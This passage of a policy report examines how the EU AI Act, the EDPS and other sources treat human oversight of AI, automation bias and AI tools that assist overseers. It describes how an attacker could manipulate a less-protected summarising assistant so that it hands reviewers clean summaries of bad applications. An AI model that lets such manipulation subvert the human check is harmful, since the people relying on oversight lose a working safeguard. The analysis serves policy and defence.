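According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep any system logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets no maximum workload, so regulators or courts would have to decide whether a reviewer with 200 files and a Friday deadline has the "necessary support".

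None of the three articles applies yet. Most high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The date for regulated products is a year later than before, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement arrangements as the reason for the postponement.

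### When the overseer's tool is also AI

None of the three articles mentions AI tools that help the overseer. The table gives a plausible reading of how the duties apply to these tools, but no court has tested that reading yet.

| Use of the assistant | Do Articles 14 and 15 cover it? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A provider builds it into a high-risk system as an oversight measure | Probably, as part of that system | The provider |
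| A deployer buys it separately to help oversee a high-risk system | Only if the assistant is itself high-risk | The deployer, through its duty to support overseers |
| It assesses people in a sensitive area, such as students' exams | Yes, unless an exemption applies | The assistant's provider, and the deployer for its use |
| It screens research grants, papers or code | Probably not | Mainly the organisation that uses it |

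The second row is the most worrying. A hospital might use a diagnostic system that meets Article 15 but oversee it with another company's summarising tool that isn't required to. An attacker could then influence the human check through the less protected tool. This gap supports Ditz and colleagues' complaint that regulation has overlooked the security of oversight.

The duty about automation bias doesn't apply to systems that are exempt from the high-risk category. Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a provider can decide for itself that a system in a sensitive area poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. One ground for exemption is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system even if its provider only meant it to support them. They suggest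 requiring providers to check their safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption.

For regulated products, whether an AI system is high-risk can depend on whether it is a "safety component". Under the European Union's amending regulation, this term excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience, and the provider determines the intended purpose. Software sold to flag likely misdiagnoses would probably qualify as a safety component. But a supplier might describe a similar tool as a convenient way to read records, even if doctors rely on it to catch mistakes. That tool could still be high-risk if it is a regulated medical product in its own right.

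Two other rules already apply. One is Article 4 of the AI Act, which covers all deployers, including the grant organisation. Since July 2026 it has required them to support their staff in developing knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

The other is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court looked at whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on an automated score, even if a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still make automated decisions under the GDPR. If the grant applicants were individuals with a lot at stake, the organisation might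 struggle to show that a person had decided on the 173 applications nobody opened.

### Whether awareness is enough

Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't expressly require them to reduce that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will simply add a notice to the instructions. They think the duty should extend to measures that work, because the same article requires effective oversight.

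The two trials by Qazi and colleagues support that view. A general notice is more like the AI course, which did not protect physicians in the first trial, than the case-by-case warnings that seemed to help in the second.

Awareness of over-reliance also wouldn't help a reviewer who followed Meyer and Kuchar's rule exactly. That reviewer would have no automation bias, but the team would still miss most targeted items.

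Article 14 places the duty concerning awareness of automation bias on the provider alone, although both the provider and the deployer can affect that bias. The provider controls the interface and instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty because Article 26 requires them to give overseers the necessary training and support. This reading is plausible, but the text doesn't state it explicitly.

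Enforcement would be difficult because one wrong decision rarely proves bias, and often nobody knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might check the timing of decisions for signs of inattention. An attack on a single item would leave only one decision to examine. Seeded test cases could provide repeated decisions with known answers.

Regulators also have no agreed threshold for effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Testing each oversight arrangement would be the most rigorous approach, but they doubt that European bodies will require such costly testing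 for every high-risk system. They also warn that measures against over-reliance can make people reject good advice.

### The EDPS's twelve flawed assumptions

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The paper offers practical guidance but no legal interpretation, and it describes twelve common assumptions as flawed.

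Two are about technology: that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven are about how people and systems work together:

- Automation does not influence human judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a human supervises the system.
- Operators have real authority to decide.
- People and machines work better in combination.
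- Operators have adequate means to override the system.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings.

The last three are that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions.

Many of the examples involve pressure from the organisation. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In a European Commission study of hiring and lending, 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Training people to recognise automation bias would not solve either problem.

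The EDPS recommends giving operators enough time, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and freedom to override it without fear of punishment. It also says organisations should not use operators as scapegoats when a system fails. It suggests external audits, a second reviewer for critical decisions, and simulated anomalies like the fake threats that airport screeners see. It prefers explainable systems, but acknowledges that explanations can increase over-reliance.

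One suggested audit measure is how often operators follow the system's recommendations. Police officers accepted those of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. As with the approval rates for coding agents, this figure can't show whether the officers were exercising judgement unless their decisions are compared with known right answers.

Two recommendations apply to reviewing assistants. The first is that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the decisions are automated and oversee the system as if it operated alone. The grant organisation would then treat the 173 unopened applications as automatic approvals and audit them separately. The EDPS also reports a proposal by Laux that organisations disclose whether human oversight itself relies on AI and, if so, with what data and methods.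 Disclosure would let an outside auditor ask who could influence the assistant, but the paper mostly covers accidental or structural failures, with little on attackers.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews research for governments without recommending particular policies. It concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability. In one randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Vinas and colleagues, by contrast, detected no effect of physicians' attitudes to AI, but their sample was much smaller.

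The report also cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower three months after AI support began. If reviewers' skills decline similarly, *u*, their miss rate without an assistant, will rise.

Proposed remedies include giving people accurate expectations of the system, making them think more slowly, holding them accountable for decisions, and running "reliance drills" that test whether staff depend on AI too much. Bengio and colleagues stress that how well these measures work depends heavily on context. People often delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so a measure that makes them do the work themselves removes some of that convenience. They describe human oversight as essential in some safety-critical uses, but limited by automation bias and by how quickly people can decide.

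### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green makes a more fundamental criticism in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems without making them safer. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility when the check fails.

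The EDPS shares this concern and gives IBM's Watson for Oncology as an example. The system sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, the system's providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. Then the public would have a chance to review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. This would move the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the institution.

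The first stage would require the grant organisation to run a test before it starts using the assistant. Reviewers would receive bad applications with the clean summaries that a deceived assistant might write, and the organisation would report how many they caught. The test would cover only the kinds of attack that the testers had thought of, so the organisation would need to repeat it as attacks changed. Publishing the details could help attackers, which complicates public review.

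A human check that works badly may still be worth keeping. People catch some errors that automated checks miss, and a named decision-maker gives applicants someone to appeal to. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error so that people keep making the decisions. Green's proposal would still allow human checks, but an agency could not use an unproven one to justify a system.

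Whether a weak check is worthwhile depends on the alternative. In the illustrative example, a reviewer who depends too much on the assistant still catches some of the targeted items it misses, so the check helps if the organisation would otherwise fully automate the decision. But the same reviewer would catch far more targeted items without the assistant. If the organisation adopted the assistant because it expected the reviewer to catch the assistant's mistakes, the oversight requirement has helped make the organisation's decisions easier to attack.
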